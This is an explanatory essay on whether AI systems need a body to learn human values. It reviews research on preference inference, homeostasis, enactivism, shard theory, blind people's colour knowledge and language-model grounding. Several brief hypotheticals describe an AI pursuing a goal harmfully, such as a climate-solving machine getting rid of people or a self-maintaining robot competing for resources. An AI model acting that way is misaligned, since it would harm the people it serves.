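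Missing bodily information can also make sensible behaviour look irrational. Animals sometimes change their choice between two good options when researchers add a poor third one. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, found this effect in starlings and showed that differences in the birds' energy state could produce it. Unlike people, who can be told about the options, animals have to learn about them by trying them, and a bird that has been trying a poor option may be hungrier. A learner that didn't know this could mistake a change in the bird's needs for a faulty choice rule.

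### The body as the person senses it

Even perfect readings of a person's body could mislead a learner. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but took no interest in a key that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates reward by estimating, largely from taste, how food or drink will affect the body. This would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. So a learner that modelled only Nora's blood chemistry would fail to explain why she likes diet cola.

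The homeostatic account covers only part of what makes things worth having. Keramati and Gutkin explain why people overeat very tasty food by adding to the reward a term T that doesn't depend on need. When T is above zero, their simulated animal keeps eating past its set point. Explaining Nora's fast would require something like a negative T, since a sandwich would bring her closer to her set point and she still doesn't want one.

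People and animals also act on needs they don't have yet. When experimenters gave animals a daily injection of alcohol, it lowered their body temperature, but if a cue always came before the injection, the drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies were compensating for the cooling that alcohol usually caused. Someone who measured their temperature but didn't know about the cue would struggle to explain the rise. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out that explaining this kind of behaviour requires modelling what the environment contains and how easily the animal can get at it, as well as the animal's internal state. Similarly, Nora may drink two glasses of water at nine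 because she is about to go into a three-hour meeting with no break, even if she isn't thirsty yet.

### Promises, babysitters and missing options

In the best-known test of children's patience, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. In *Rational Snacking* (2013), Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin first let 28 young children find out whether the adult running the test kept promises. The adult promised each child better art supplies and then better stickers. Half of the children received them, and the other half received an apology instead. Each child then took the marshmallow test. Children with the reliable adult waited about twelve minutes on average, and nine of the fourteen lasted the full fifteen. Children with the unreliable adult waited about three minutes, and only one of the fourteen lasted the full time.

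Suppose a child dislikes waiting as much as losing half a marshmallow. She should wait if she thinks the second one is more likely than not to arrive, and otherwise eat the first one straight away. A learner that saw only the waiting times would conclude that one group of children was far more impatient than the other, although the experimenters had assigned the children to groups at random. The study was small, and broken promises may have upset the children as well as lowering their expectations. Either way, the difference came from what had just happened to them, so it is weak evidence about any lasting taste for marshmallows.

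A learner can also be wrong about what a person is able to do. Take Nora's colleague Ben, who is bringing up a small daughter alone. Over twenty evenings he has a babysitter on only four, and he goes out on three of those. He therefore spends seventeen evenings at home. If the learner assumes that he could have gone out every night, the noisy-rational rule makes staying in worth about 1.7 points more to him than going out. The four evenings when he had a choice suggest the opposite, that going out is worth about 1.1 points more. If Ben's employer starts paying for a sitter every night, the learner will predict that he goes out 15% of the time, when the true figure is closer to 75%. (Four evenings are too few to be confident about, but at least they are evidence about the right question.)

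In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied what happens when a robot makes this kind of mistake about the options a person chose from. Some wrong assumptions did no harm on average, but others were extremely harmful and led the robot to infer the opposite of what it should have, as the learner does about Ben's evenings.

Transport researchers meet the same problem in travel records. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of methods for learning from people's journeys, describes a traveller who seems to prefer staying at home, when the real reason may be childcare, a lack of usable transport, or activities missing from the data. It also describes a driver who avoids a toll road. She may dislike the price, have to reach a school by a deadline, have no access to a vehicle, not know about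 the road, or be avoiding traffic caused by other drivers, or the GPS record may have a gap. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit all six cases.

Tran and colleagues recommend modelling four things separately: what the person can do, what she wants, how she chooses, and how her behaviour gets into the data. They would treat a closed road or a legal ban as a limit on what she can do, whereas a careless modeller might treat it as a strong dislike. That modeller would then wrongly predict that she will keep avoiding the road after it reopens. They also find that the evidence from transport is strongest on planning across large networks and predicting schedules, and still limited on what happens after a real intervention such as a new toll. Researchers have therefore rarely tested learned travel preferences under the conditions that would expose a wrong assumption.

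### The surroundings as the person understands them

If Nora doesn't know that the canteen is shut, a learner that does know will misread her walk there. The same can happen with any gap in what a person knows. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows it is unlocked, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she likes fast food.

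Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption when it infers the reward function R from a person's path ζ and the true transition probabilities T. Rane and colleagues have the learner infer R together with T̃, the simplified version of the world that the person is planning with:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Rane and colleagues give a limit on how much a learner can lose by using T in place of T̃. The limit is the largest mismatch between the two, multiplied by the largest possible reward and by γ/(1 − γ)². The last factor is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 90 when γ is 0.9, so the potential loss grows quickly for people who plan far ahead. Because the limit doesn't tell us how much loss to expect in practice, they also ran simulations.

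The experiment used small mazes with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some blocks had light-coloured notches that a walker could pass through, though not every walker noticed them. In the hardest case, the simulated walker preferred pink but didn't know about the notches, and could reach the pink goal in only one maze out of three. The standard learner confidently concluded that this walker preferred yellow. The learner that also inferred what the walker knew correctly concluded that it preferred pink.

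Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly said that the walker preferred pink, and in the other three, 98% or 99% were correct. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the learner that modelled the walker's knowledge and at 0.76 with those of the standard learner, though four cases are very few for a correlation. The instructions told participants that some walkers might miss the notches, and that everyone takes their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. So the experiment shows that people can use this kind of information when someone points it out, but it is weaker evidence that they would think of it themselves.

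The software's designers also helped it by telling it exactly which misunderstanding to look for. Rane and colleagues accept that a hard-coded list wouldn't be enough in real situations, which have countless features a person might overlook. Their everyday examples show why the problem is still worth solving. Someone who doesn't apply for financial support may never have heard of it, and a driver who starts to merge into another car probably hasn't seen it. An assistant that took either behavior as a preference would make things worse.

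### Which claim does this support?

These cases strongly support the claim about the model of the person. In each, a learner goes wrong because it leaves out something about the person's body, history, options or knowledge, and adding it fixes the error or at least makes a fix possible. Much of the evidence comes from animals, simulations and worked arithmetic, so we can't infer much from it about how often real assistants make such mistakes. But the same reasoning applies to any species. If someone's choices depend on a variable that changes, a learner that leaves it out will sooner or later mispredict them.

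This claim risks being too easy to defend, because a learner could explain away any behaviour by assuming enough hidden hunger, missing babysitters and unnoticed doors. The learner therefore needs separate evidence for these factors. Ben's evenings at home fit a lack of childcare, but they also fit a dislike of parties. Checking the sitter's calendar or asking Ben would help to tell these apart.

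These studies offer little support for the claim about the learner's body. The software that worked out the maze walker's preference had no body, and nearly a third of the human participants got the same case wrong despite a lifetime of walking around obstacles. A learner that had itself been thirsty might be quicker to suspect thirst in Nora, but none of these studies tests that. They also provide no evidence for or against the claim about motivation.

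These examples partly support the claim about the data. A record of choices alone lacks information that the learner needs, but Nora and Ben could each supply it in a sentence. That is harder for someone who doesn't know what her body is doing, as with the pills that dulled Nora's appetite. A person short of sodium could tell an assistant that she craved salt, but she might need a blood test to find out why.

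## Are human values rooted in the body, or built mostly from language and culture?

How much an AI assistant misses by relying on Nora's messages depends on what her values consist of. If her organs have interests that her brain can't report, her messages leave most of them out. If her values are mainly ideas she picked up from other people, her messages and other people's writing may be the best evidence of them.

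### Do organs have interests?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that research on aligning AI with people was really about aligning it with their brains, because researchers study what people say and choose, and both come from the brain. But the body also regulates its blood sugar and temperature, repairs wounds and fights tumours. Miller suggests treating whatever the body reliably maintains as a kind of revealed preference, much as we might say a thermostat's goal is to keep a house warm, although it feels nothing. We are unaware of most of this activity, and he points out that if we could report it, nobody would have needed to dissect corpses to learn anatomy.

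Miller also notes that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and 0.5% of its cells, and imagines the organs voting in proportion. This argument is hard to take seriously because most of the body's cells are red blood cells, which should not decide what a person does.

Miller's best example is a self-driving car that is about to crash. How it steers and brakes may affect who gets hurt and how. As a professor, Miller would want the car to protect his eyes, brain and hands. A dancer might care more about her knees, ankles and spine, and a parent about the baby in the back seat. If a passenger has a new hip, the car should try to spare that leg. The car therefore needs more information about its passengers than that they would rather live than die.

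This shows that the car needs detailed knowledge of bodies, but not that bodies have values. The professor's body maintains his knees much as the dancer's body maintains hers. The car should treat the two people differently because they want to do different things with their knees.

Miller's medical examples raise the same difficulty. He suggests that an assistant might do well to side with the body of a teenager with anorexia who refuses food while her heart is close to failing. But for a terminally ill patient who is in severe pain and wants to die, he thinks we might want the assistant to side with the brain. Both bodies are working to stay alive, so their supposed preferences can't explain why we should treat the two people differently. We can explain the difference better by considering each person as a whole. The girl's illness is distorting her judgement and she may later be glad that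 someone stepped in, whereas the patient has thought about his situation and would stand by his decision.

If we infer the body's interests from its evolutionary functions, we also reach conclusions that few people would accept. Miller observes that, in terms of passing on genes, the rest of the body exists to help the testes and ovaries. An assistant that used this as a guide to Nora's interests would object to her taking the contraceptive pill.

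Most of Miller's other cases involve someone who cares about an outcome but can't perceive the processes that determine it. A pregnant woman wants a healthy baby, and can say so, but she can't feel what is happening in the placenta. To help her, an assistant needs general knowledge about pregnancy, which it can get from text, and information about her own pregnancy, which may require a scan. This supports the claim about the model of the person and partly supports the claim about the data. Bodily signs matter even more when someone can't communicate at all, as with newborns and patients in a coma.

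Miller worries that we may build very capable AI decades before we understand the body well enough to align AI with it. One reader replied that we could give the AI the general aim of protecting people's bodies and let it learn the details. It could be cautious until it had learned them. For example, a robot that didn't know how much force its sparring partner's elbow could take might decline to fight.

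### Valence as a slope

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, propose that feelings originate in the body. Bacteria and worms find food by taxis, moving towards higher concentrations of chemicals that attract them and away from those that repel them. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that animals with brains later used the same mechanism to steer through states of their own bodies, such as being hungrier or warmer. Valence, or how good or bad a feeling is, would then depend on whether the animal is moving towards or away from states that attract it.

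To put this in symbols, let A(z) be how attractive position z is to an animal, given its present needs. The proposed signal is the rate at which the logarithm of A changes as the animal moves:

valence ≈ d/dt log A(z) = |∇ log A| × speed × cos θ

Here |∇ log A| is the steepness of the slope and θ is the angle between the animal's heading and the steepest way up. Suppose a worm crawls at 0.2 millimetres per second through a chemical that gets 10% more concentrated with every millimetre. The signal is about 0.019 per second if the worm heads straight up the slope, half that at 60 degrees, and −0.019 if it heads straight down. Because of the logarithm, only relative changes count, so a faint trail can give as large a signal as a strong one. Sennesh and Ramstead cite evidence that the worm's sensory neurons respond in this way, but there is still no direct evidence that neurons sensing the inside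 of the body do.

Sennesh and Ramstead chose the worm *C. elegans* partly because biologists have mapped its whole nervous system. The worm also barely learns to connect a cue now with a reward later, so its movements reflect what it senses at that moment. An observer doesn't have to work out what it expects, as we had to with Nora and the locked canteen. In their model, the worm climbs the slope with some random wobble. Mathematically, this implies that, as long as its needs stay the same, it will in the long run spend twice as much time in a place where A is twice as high. Someone who followed it for long enough could map everything it is drawn to.

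Sennesh and Ramstead hope that interoception can make people's values easier to identify too. If we knew how bodily states give rise to feelings, we could reject some competing explanations of the same behaviour, such as the theory that Nora hates relief from hunger and goes to the canteen because she always does what she likes least.

This is a reasonable hope for hunger, thirst and cold, but less so for harder cases. The worm's wants are easy to infer because, in the model, it wants whatever it moves towards. Nora tells everyone she means to leave work at six but stays until eight, so what she does may differ from what she wants. Measuring her heart rate might not tell us what she wants, because, as Sennesh and Ramstead point out, we can experience a racing heart as attraction or as the effect of exercise, depending on what we believe.

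Nora's fast is harder still to explain, because following the slope of her hunger would lead her to the sandwich. Sennesh and Ramstead could reply that people follow a landscape of the feelings they expect in the long run. They acknowledge that a model of humans would have to include concepts, learning over time and an understanding of other minds, none of which the worm model has. But if the model can include any feeling Nora might expect, many different landscapes will fit her fast.

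They conclude that an aligned AI must represent people's feelings and beliefs, which is the claim about the model of the person again.

### Should we build machines that resemble us?

Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* proposes making AI as similar to humans as possible. A machine told to solve climate change might get rid of people, because nothing in that goal makes their survival relevant. Most researchers respond by looking for a better way to define the goal. Cannon puts Stuart Russell in this group, although Russell wants machines to start out unsure of what people want and to learn it from their behaviour. Cannon thinks we should ask why anything is relevant to us at all. A living cell is the kind of thing that has to keep rebuilding itself by taking in some substances and expelling others, so the difference between food and waste matters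 to it.

He argues that what a being values depends on what is relevant to it, which depends on what kind of being it is. He concludes that beings of a similar kind will share values, and that we should therefore give AI a body, surroundings and a precarious existence like ours.

The second step doesn't work as it stands. Nora and Ben are very similar, but if both are hungry and there is one sandwich left, their similarity puts them in conflict because each values their own lunch. A robot that had to keep itself going might likewise compete for the last free socket. Cannon accepts that similarity guarantees nothing, and mentions that humans have built nuclear weapons to use against one another. He also regards his approach as compatible with the usual ones, and warns that a more human-like machine might lose the advantages of a tireless one.

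The first step is more convincing, but it is about having values, and learning someone else's is a different matter. A vet can learn what matters to a cow without having a cow's body. If a cow's values depend on what kind of animal it is, then studying cows is a good way to learn them. Cannon's premise therefore gives an outsider a way to start learning another's values.

In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge suggest giving an agent a drive to maximise its "empowerment", roughly how much its actions influence what it can sense afterwards. If a robot has four possible moves and each one reliably leads to a different result, its empowerment is two bits. If it is stuck in a corner where every move has the same result, its empowerment is zero. Such a drive is hard to classify as coming from inside or outside the agent, because the designers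 choose the formula but the robot's body and surroundings determine what the formula makes relevant. Stairs would matter to a robot with legs in a way that they would not to a robot on wheels. A person would not necessarily matter to either robot, except as something that increased or reduced its options.

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic. He argues that fully general intelligence requires a body, and that AI systems with bodies would come to share our moral foundations, including coordination, social life and a recognition that resources are shared. But human history shows that needing the same resources can lead to theft as easily as to sharing.

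An enactive view doesn't require building human-like machines, either. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) treats enactivism as a way to evaluate ordinary generative AI. Johnson argues that models, people and institutions shape values together, so an evaluation should look at how they interact. If she is right, an assistant may change Nora's values while learning them.

### Concepts with a feeling attached

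Sotala gives both bodily rewards and learned concepts a role in human values. He argues against defining values as preferences, partly by citing a test in which children get the treats on whichever tray they don't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats instead of the one with two, even though they understand the rule. Judging by their choices alone, we would have to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

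Sotala suggests that people form concepts that group together situations in which they have been rewarded, and that these concepts become values when people come to value them for their own sake. The rewards include food and relief from pain, but also pleasant emotions and moral approval. In his view, the brain records much of what it has learned by giving each concept a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, which can change with the state of the body. The salt-starved rats described earlier fit this view well. The feeling can also spread from one concept to another, so someone who was attacked in a street may come to feel afraid at the thought of walking there.

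Sotala finds some support in a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. It tended to represent two game positions similarly when they were about equally promising, even if they looked quite different on the screen. The program had no body, so grouping situations by their value doesn't require one, although the program did need a score to learn from.

Culture matters because customs affect which concepts people form. Sotala cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's example of temples in Orissa, India. Foreigners and dogs may go near the entrance, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the priest may enter the inner sanctum. A child who grows up following such rules may later find the idea of sacredness obvious. The child learns much of this by walking around and being stopped at doors, so people may learn a value from their culture without learning it from words.

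To learn someone's values, an AI system would first work out what that person finds rewarding, then map which concepts they have come to associate with good or bad feelings. It could use this map to estimate how they would feel about something new. For example, American law once held that a landowner owned the air above the land, with no upper limit, which became a problem when aeroplanes arrived. In 1946, the Supreme Court confirmed that the airways were public. To predict whether landowners would accept this, an AI system would have needed to know more than their belief that "I own everything above my land". If it knew why they cared about their land, it could have worked out that a plane far overhead took very little from them.

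Sotala would also have the system check its own plans against the map. If Nora would disapprove of the system rewiring her brain to make her enjoy everything, it shouldn't do it. The system needs a good model of Nora's feelings, but it doesn't need feelings of its own. Sotala concedes that his theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. It also fails to predict the known result that less emotional people tend to make more "utilitarian" judgements, in which they weigh up the total good and harm.

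### Values learned the way a language model learns

In 2023, Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, proposed that human values are mainly linguistic concepts and only loosely tied to innate drives. He warned that his account was speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

Millidge describes three systems in the brain. Much of the cortex learns to predict what we will see and hear, as a language model learns to predict text, and forms concepts in the process. A group of deeper structures learns from rewards such as food. The prefrontal cortex, at the front, makes plans and can use these concepts in them.

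When Nora is very hungry, the reward from food largely determines what she does. But when she is fed, warm and safe, such rewards have little influence on how she spends a Tuesday evening. Millidge thinks that people then rely on their idea of what they *should* do, which they have mostly absorbed from those around them. Because other people praise them for living up to such ideas and blame them for falling short, they come to associate good and bad feelings with the ideas and start to pursue them for their own sake.

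Millidge draws here on shard theory, developed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit. Over time, this comes to influence the person's decisions in some situations and not in others. Millidge thinks the most important results of this process are habits of thought, more than habits of behaviour.

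Millidge's account explains some things that are hard to explain with a purely bodily theory. People can change their values after reading a book, while their need for water stays the same. They also tend to hold political opinions in bundles, even when the issues have no logical connection. According to Millidge, repeatedly hearing two ideas mentioned together brings them closer in the mind, until approval of one spreads to the other. He thinks most propaganda works this way.

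If people learn values this way, an AI system trained on similar material should form similar concepts without ever being hungry or afraid. Millidge treats getting the system to act on those concepts as a separate, harder problem.

One commenter objected that some people have trouble putting their values into words, and that we can value one meaning of a word and not another. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts, which he thinks mostly correspond to words. That makes his theory of human values more plausible, but it weakens the case for learning values from text. Nora, for example, may have formed her concept of comfort from years of chairs, blankets and hugs, and the word "comfort" can match that concept without conveying everything in it.

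### Kulveit's objections

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, welcomed Millidge's project but disagreed with his conclusion. He pointed out that evolution had to get people to reproduce as well as eat and find shelter, and it probably gave them drives, such as a desire for status, that stay active after they have eaten. Millidge agreed that status is directly rewarding, and added that such drives influence which ideas about values spread. But he said that people gain status by living up to whatever those around them admire, so the same drive can lead to very different lives. Nora might win admiration at work by staying until eight, and in her religious community by fasting. An AI assistant needs information about what each group admires to predict what she will do, and about how much she cares about admiration to predict how hard she will try when nobody is looking.

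Kulveit also argued that a lot of evolutionarily older computation runs "on the body" and supplies the brain with rewards. Millidge's reply didn't address this, but Kulveit explained it more fully in another discussion. Organisms were finding food and avoiding danger long before any of them had a brain, so machinery for pursuing goals already existed when brains evolved. The easiest way for evolution to give a brain those goals was to connect it to the older machinery through interoception. For example, Nora's genes only have to make her brain work to get rid of hunger. Her brain can learn what food looks like, so her genes don't need to contain a description of a sandwich.

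This plausibly explains how hunger and fear get into the brain, and it suggests that innate drives are richer than Millidge allows. Kulveit thought it would also explain love of family, but someone who replied to him couldn't see how, and he didn't describe a mechanism. Even if Kulveit is entirely right, his account explains how evolution gave people their goals, and an assistant has other ways to find out whether Nora loves her sister.

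Kulveit also argued that the brain's picture of the world isn't neutral, because rewards steer what it learns. Millidge thought the picture was mostly independent of a person's goals, but agreed that goals affect what people pay attention to, and therefore what they learn from. Another commenter said that babies stare at faces long before they have any practical need to. Millidge answered that this speeds up learning, but that a system with enough data would learn about faces anyway.

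The most important objection to learning values from text is that a system might mostly learn whatever spreads well. This would follow if, as Kulveit suspects, the part of the mind that talks also keeps track of social norms. He gives the example of someone who feels compassion, meets a movement that offers a system for acting on it, and ends up recruiting for the movement. Millidge grants that this happens but is not convinced that it is bad, since people can come to care about an outside goal only if it draws on a motive they already have.

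That answers the complaint that ideas exploit our drives, but it doesn't answer the worry about the evidence. Suppose Nora values her afternoon nap as much as her career, but writes about her career every week because her colleagues respond, and never mentions the nap. If most people do the same, a system that learns from their writing will underestimate how much people value naps, and more of the same writing won't correct the error. Private messages, direct questions or a record of when she naps might help. Kulveit's objection therefore partly supports the claim about the data, but it applies more to public writing than to language.

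Millidge and Kulveit also disagreed about what people would want after reflection. Millidge had said that many people would like to rely less on instinct and habit and more on deliberate planning. Kulveit guessed that many would prefer to be more spontaneous and more in touch with their bodies. Neither offered evidence beyond his own impressions. Millidge said he wasn't sure his picture of values would survive such reflection, and that he was thinking of near-future AI systems.

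### Where a value comes from and what it takes to learn it

Even if Sennesh and Ramstead are right that every human value grew out of bodily feelings, it doesn't follow that a learner needs a body. How a person came to have a value is a separate question from how somebody else can find out about it. For example, Nora can't stand oysters because she was once violently ill after eating some, but an assistant can learn about her dislike from the words "no oysters, please".

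Knowing the origin of a value can still help predict when the value will change. If Nora avoided oysters only because her doctor told her to during a pregnancy, she might want them again after the birth. If the smell makes her feel sick, the doctor's permission will make no difference. Sotala similarly distinguishes things we still value after the original reward has gone from things that lose their appeal without it. So the assistant has a good reason to ask Nora why she avoids oysters, but it can understand her answer without having been sick.

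A body lets a learner explore, but *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that this control over one's own inputs shows, at most, that learning with a body may be more efficient. Sotala cites a similar advantage for emotions. In an experiment by Marinier and Laird (2008), a simple program with emotion-like signals learned faster than a standard one because it got feedback on its progress along the way instead of only when it reached its goal. Efficiency matters a great deal when data are scarce, but the problem is then a shortage of data, which more recordings would reduce.

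Even if Millidge is right that most of our values come from culture, text alone may not be enough to learn them. Children absorb culture while living in bodies that can be hurt, and he describes values as the product of real-life experience as well as text. A child who hears that it is cruel to pull the cat's tail already knows what it is like to have her hair pulled. If that experience helps her understand "cruel", a system that learns only from text might end up with a different concept, even if it learns the same way she does.

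LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. Nora's fast is a good example, since an assistant could not learn her reason for it from any sensor. But her hunger is part of what the fast means to her, so language may be necessary for learning about the fast but not enough. Whether it is enough depends on how much a learner that has never been hungry can find out about hunger from what people say and write.

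## How much of what bodies teach can be learned from language alone?

People born blind learn about colours largely from what others say and do, and the few people born unable to feel pain learn about toothache the same way. If they end up knowing much the same as everyone else, language probably conveys a lot of what the missing sense would have taught them. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because a person born blind can still touch things and get hungry.

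### What people born blind know about colour

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that people born blind understand colour much better than the philosopher John Locke supposed. Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow while believing that yellow was a texture. The blind people in the study expected two bananas to be the same colour and, according to the National Eye Institute's account of the work (2021), understood why. They also drew much the same conclusions as sighted people about the colours of invented objects, by considering what kind of thing each object was. Emma Barratt, describing the study for the British Psychological Society, wrote that this knowledge almost certainly comes from language.

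The blind participants did less well on plain facts. They were less likely than sighted people to say that a banana is yellow, although they understood why bananas tend to be the same color as each other and cars don't.

Sighted people tend to make the odd judgment that red is heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age did too, though less strongly.

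### What they know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people born blind, 20 sighted people in the laboratory and another 35 sighted people online. In the main task, the blind participants and the sighted laboratory participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The researchers compared which animals each group tended to put together. To estimate how easy each feature is to put into words, they also measured how consistently sighted people used the same few words to describe their piles.

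| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting it into words (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

(A correlation of 1 means that two sets of judgements rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

Blind people did worst on colour, the easiest feature to describe. They should have done best on it if they had learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they treated bats as having the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. This method fails for colour because nothing about the ancestry or habitat of pigs and flamingos suggests that both are pink.

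Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) offered a different explanation in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*: sighted people's language doesn't help anyone learn the typical colours of animals. Although colour is easy to describe, people rarely mention that a crow is black when everyone in the conversation already knows it. If this explanation is right, the poor result for colour doesn't rule out learning from descriptions, because blind people may not have heard them.

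The group results also hide differences between individuals. When participants ranked animals by size, the two groups' average rankings were almost identical. But a typical blind participant's ranking agreed only 50% with the online group's ranking, compared with 81% for a typical sighted participant. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) notes that in this work both groups knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

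Blind and sighted people can judge similarity differently without either lacking knowledge. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that they disagree more about how similar two birds are than about how similar two places are. But sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on looks when they compare animals, while experts and people who live closer to nature pay more attention to behavior. A blind person who groups crows with doves for a reason other than plumage may be using a different standard of similarity.

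Facts about what people value probably vary in the same way. Someone who had never been hungry could work out that hunger makes people irritable and worse at sitting through long meetings, because hunger is connected to many other things people talk about. But a learner can't deduce Nora's dislike of oysters from general knowledge, just as it can't deduce the colour of a flamingo, so somebody has to mention it.

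### How people who feel no pain judge the pain of others

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can burn a hand or break a bone without feeling pain. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer (2006) asked roughly a dozen of them to judge how much pain other people were in, and compared their answers with those of people who feel pain normally.

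The patients rated painful situations described in words much as other people did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of people getting hurt, with no grimace or cry to show how much it hurt, they gave lower and more variable ratings and found the clips less upsetting. Patients who scored higher on a measure of emotional empathy gave higher ratings. The researchers did not find this pattern in the comparison group.

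This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim about the learner's body, at least for pain. People who had never felt an ordinary injury could still judge from a description how much it would hurt someone else. They had difficulty with injuries that nobody had described or reacted to. An assistant might have the same difficulty if its camera showed Nora shutting her finger in a drawer without making a sound.

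The study was small, and the patients had other experience to draw on. They had grown up watching other people wince, and they could be frightened or sad. We also can't tell whether their ratings were lower because they lacked memories of pain or because they were less upset by what they saw. If they were less upset, giving a machine more facts about injuries might not reproduce the other viewers' response.

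### What language models recover about words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked language models the same kinds of questions in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared the models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from two large surveys of people. For "flower", the questions included how exciting the word is, how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and how much through actions of the torso. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience each thing.

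The questions fell into three groups. Seven were about properties such as pleasantness, excitement, size and how easy something is to imagine. Six were about the senses, including interoception, and five were about movements of different parts of the body. Agreement with people was strong for most of the first group, weaker for the senses and generally weakest for movement.

The researchers also checked whether each of four models agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that the model did worse in 16 of the 28 comparisons in the first group, but in only 4 of the 24 for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement.

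The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and the first version of Gemini, are now old. The researchers collected the GPT ratings in the early summer of 2023. They later found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, performed about as well as GPT-4 and had similar weaknesses.

Emotion was among the things the models recovered well, which is the most important result for value learning. Their ratings of valence correlated with people's at 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.78 for PaLM. So a system can learn that people regard hunger as bad and holidays as good without experiencing either. The correlations were lower for arousal, which is how excited or calm a word makes people feel, at around 0.65 for three of the models. GPT-4's fell to 0.43 when the researchers compared it with a second survey, but people's own arousal ratings also differed a good deal between the two surveys.

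Xu and colleagues counted emotion as "non-sensorimotor" because the questions didn't name a sense or a body part. They say emotions may still depend on the body. Their results show that people write enough about which things feel good or bad for a model to reproduce people's ratings, but the results don't show where the feelings come from.

Interoception belonged to the weaker group on average, but the models differed widely. GPT-4 matched individual people's ratings almost as well as another person would, while GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini did much worse. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 understood hunger as well as a person does. The ratings measure how far people experience something through sensations inside the body, not how Nora feels at noon. And since individual ratings are noisy, a model that gives something like the average answer will tend to match each of them quite well.

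### What adding pictures does

Developers trained GPT-3.5 and PaLM on text alone, and their successors, GPT-4 and Gemini, on pictures as well. Xu and colleagues found that the successors improved most on questions connected with sight, including how easily people can imagine something and how they experience it by touch. How strongly a question was connected with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

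OpenAI and Google also changed other things between these models and haven't published the details, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the pictures were responsible, they helped with touch as well, which suggests that a learner may not need every sense to learn about all of them. That would partly support the claim about the data, but not the claim about the learner's body, because training on photographs doesn't give a model a body.

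The results for movement are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may not describe their movements very often, or that learning about movement may depend more on making the movements oneself. In the first case, better recordings or more detailed descriptions would help. In the second, the learner might need arms and legs, or at least a great deal of data from someone else's movements. The study can't separate these explanations, but the wording of the question clearly matters. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.66 on the original question, about actions of the hand and arm, and at 0.88 on a different survey, about grasping things.

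### Having information and using it

Rating a word is an unusual task because the question specifies what the model should consider. In ordinary conversation, nobody asks an assistant how strongly fasting involves sensations inside the body. When the assistant plans Nora's Thursday, it has to bring up without being asked that she will be tired.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested something closer to this. They gave 21 language models abstract words such as "justice" and asked for the properties, situations or associations that came to mind. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which are several generations newer than the ones Xu and colleagues used. In the first experiment, each model listed four properties for each of 293 words, and did this ten times. The researchers sorted the answers into four types: the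 senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social matters, and associations with other words.

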